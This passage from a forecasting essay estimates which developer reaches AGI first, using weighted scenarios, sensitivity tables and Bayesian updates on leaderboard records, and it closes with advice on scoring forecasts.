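| Log-odds average, extremized | 46.5% | 37.0% | 16.5% |

The choice of average hardly changes the result, but extremizing lowers Anthropic's probability by almost five points. Extremizing is hard to justify here because people who forecast the AGI race mostly read the same leaderboards and reports, so they have little separate information to combine.

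Log-odds averaging has a drawback for outsiders. If one forecaster gives an outsider a 1% chance and another gives it 25%, the plain average is 13% but the log-odds average is only about 5%. If any forecaster says 0%, the log-odds average is 0% whatever the others think.

### An illustrative forecast of who reaches AGI first

The forecast below is illustrative, and its inputs are judgements informed by the earlier evidence but not calculated from it. It uses four scenarios, merging the two earlier ones in which states intervene and adding one in which an outsider finds a new method. A future that fits several scenarios counts only under the one that describes what decided the winner. Exactly one scenario therefore applies to each future, so a plain weighted average is the right way to combine the scenarios' forecasts.

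| Scenario | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead keeps rotating | 55% | 35% | 35% | 22% | 8% |
| Research automation locks in a leader | 20% | 42% | 38% | 15% | 5% |
| States intervene | 15% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An outsider finds a new method | 10% | 12% | 12% | 16% | 60% |
| **Combined** | 100% | **33%** | **32%** | **20%** | **15%** |

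Anthropic's chance, for example, is 0.55 × 35 + 0.20 × 42 + 0.15 × 25 + 0.10 × 12, or 32.6%. Its one-point lead over OpenAI comes only from the lock-in scenario and is far too small to be meaningful. All the figures assume that somebody eventually builds AGI. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody ever will would multiply each figure by 0.9.

### What a critic could change

The rotating-lead scenario gets the most weight because the ECI lead has changed developers 11 times since GPT-4, and OpenAI roughly tied with Fable 5.2 within eight days. The 8% for anyone else is the earlier estimate for the next change of leader. The split between the other three is much more debatable. Someone who trusts the full ECI record, in which OpenAI's long-run share is 77%, could raise OpenAI to 50% in this scenario. Google's chips and its wins on Arena could also justify making Google the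 favourite.

The main evidence for lock-in is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. A Council on Foreign Relations article called Anthropic's June report on self-improving AI arguably more important than the government order against its models that month. A critic who agrees could double the weight of the lock-in scenario. If lock-in begins as early as 2027, Anthropic is the developer most likely to benefit, and 42% looks low.

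Models' poor results when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method count against going that far, as does Anthropic's decision to slow itself down. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, although Anthropic itself waits only 14 days. At the recent pace, scores rise by 2.3 to 3.5 ECI points in 60 to 90 days, about half to two thirds of the margin by which Fable 5.2 took the lead.

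State intervention gets a weight of only 15%, even though the chance of another forced withdrawal before November 2030 is about two in three, because most withdrawals would be too short to change the winner. The split is even because it is hard to guess which developer a government would stop or support. A critic could reasonably double the weight, since the developers themselves are now asking for intervention. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government in a letter to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

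The outsider scenario is based on DeepSeek-R1 and the fat-tail estimates. DeepSeek-R1 closed most of a ten-point gap in 25 days, and in the fat-tail estimates, an outsider ten points behind had a 4% to 16% chance of overtaking with its next model. Even after finding a better method, the outsider wins only 60% of the time in this scenario, because richer rivals can copy the method. A critic who expects AGI around 2050 should give this scenario much more weight, since a late date favours outsiders.

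| Change to the forecast | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 32% | 20% | 15% |
| Move 10 points from rotation to the outsider | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Move 15 points from rotation to state intervention | 31% | 30% | 21% | 18% |
| Move 20 points from rotation to lock-in | 34% | 32% | 19% | 15% |
| The same, with lock-in chances of 65/20/12/3 | 43% | 25% | 18% | 14% |
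| Rotation chances of 25/50/17/8 | 27% | 40% | 18% | 15% |
| Rotation chances of 29/28/35/8 | 29% | 28% | 28% | 15% |

Changing the scenario weights changes the chance that "anyone else" wins by up to five points but barely affects the order of the top three. A critic who wants to make one company a clear favourite has to change the companies' chances within a scenario. For example, doubling the weight of the lock-in scenario adds only about one point to Anthropic's chance, unless the critic also thinks Anthropic would be the company locked in.

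This forecast differs most from Metaculus on Google, which has a 20% chance in this forecast and had a 33% chance on Metaculus in June. A forecaster who trusted both equally would average them and get about 30% for Anthropic and 27% each for OpenAI and Google.

### Updating on a new record

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which news should change a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if Google wins / chance of the news if Google doesn't win)

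Suppose a new Gemini model takes the ECI record in spring 2027. A forecaster might think this had a 50% chance of happening if Google is going to build AGI first and a 40% chance if it isn't. Google's 20% chance of being first is equivalent to odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 50/40 gives 0.31, which raises Google's chance to 24%.

The two chances are close because developers that won't win the race also set records. The record has changed hands often (Globaia counts 12 times, one more than the count here). At the same pace, it would change hands about a dozen more times by November 2030, and each of the three leaders would probably hold it at some point.

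Losing the record is also evidence. In 2025 Google held it for 16 days and later for 23 days. If Google has a 50% chance of losing it again within a month when it is the eventual winner, and a 60% chance when it isn't, a loss would lower its odds of winning to 0.26, or a 21% chance. Gaining and then losing the record would together raise Google's chance by one percentage point.

Most past records were also within the margin of error. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes the scores of both the model it beat in March 2025 and the model that beat it 16 days later.

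A much larger margin would be stronger evidence. No developer has taken the record by ten points since GPT-4. If Google did, a forecaster might consider that result four times as likely if Google is the eventual winner as if it is not. Google's chance would then rise from 20% to 50%.

The forecaster should also reconsider the scenario weights. Suppose the chance that a rival overtakes Anthropic by the summer is 40% if research automation has locked in a leader and 80% otherwise. If a rival overtakes Anthropic, the weight on the lock-in scenario falls from 20% to 11%, but Anthropic's overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point, because its chance is almost as high if the lead rotates.

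News about a model deserves more weight in a forecast for the end of the month than in a longer-range one. Meta's price for having the top Arena model at the end of October rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched Muse Wonder, 商傳媒 reported. Traders therefore treated the launch as about 2.4 times as likely if Meta was going to win as if it was going to lose. Meta lost, but that was the likely result even at 3.5%, so it doesn't show that traders overreacted.

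### Keeping score

A forecaster should record the date, the exact question and the probabilities in advance, and keep the old version of the forecast after each update. AI Forecast Ledger does something similar for other people's forecasts, linking news items to archived sources and to the predictions they bear on. For example, it linked OpenAI's November call for a slower pace to a forecast about a superhuman coder in 2027. A question about a ranking should also say which version of the ranking it uses, because rankings change. Artificial Analysis is already planning another version of its index, with a larger share of private tests.

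Nobody can score the AGI forecast itself for years, but each scenario suggests questions that resolve sooner:

- **Rotation:** which developer will hold the ECI record on 30 June 2027?
- **Lock-in:** will the gap between first and second place grow over the next three major launches?
- **State intervention:** will a government force another leading model off the market by December 2027? The earlier estimate was 30% to 45%.
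- **Outsider:** will the next developer to take the ECI lead be one that has never held it? The earlier estimate was 8%.

These questions test the inputs separately, so a forecaster who does badly on one knows which part of the forecast to reconsider.

Every forecast also needs to reserve some probability for winners that nobody listed, and how much depends on how detailed the list is. In three of the 15 months of results compiled by DeFi Rate, none of the models listed on Kalshi came first. Laplace's rule puts the chance of that next month at 4/17, or 24%. No unlisted company won Polymarket's contract in those 15 months, so the same rule gives an unlisted company only a 1/17, or 6%, chance.

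For AGI, the 15% for anyone else has to cover Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers, government projects and start-ups that don't exist yet. Setting it to zero would be a serious mistake, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A forecaster who divided the 15% among the three leaders in proportion to their chances would get a Brier score about 0.04 better than one who kept it aside if Anthropic won, but about 0.37 worse if an unlisted start-up won.
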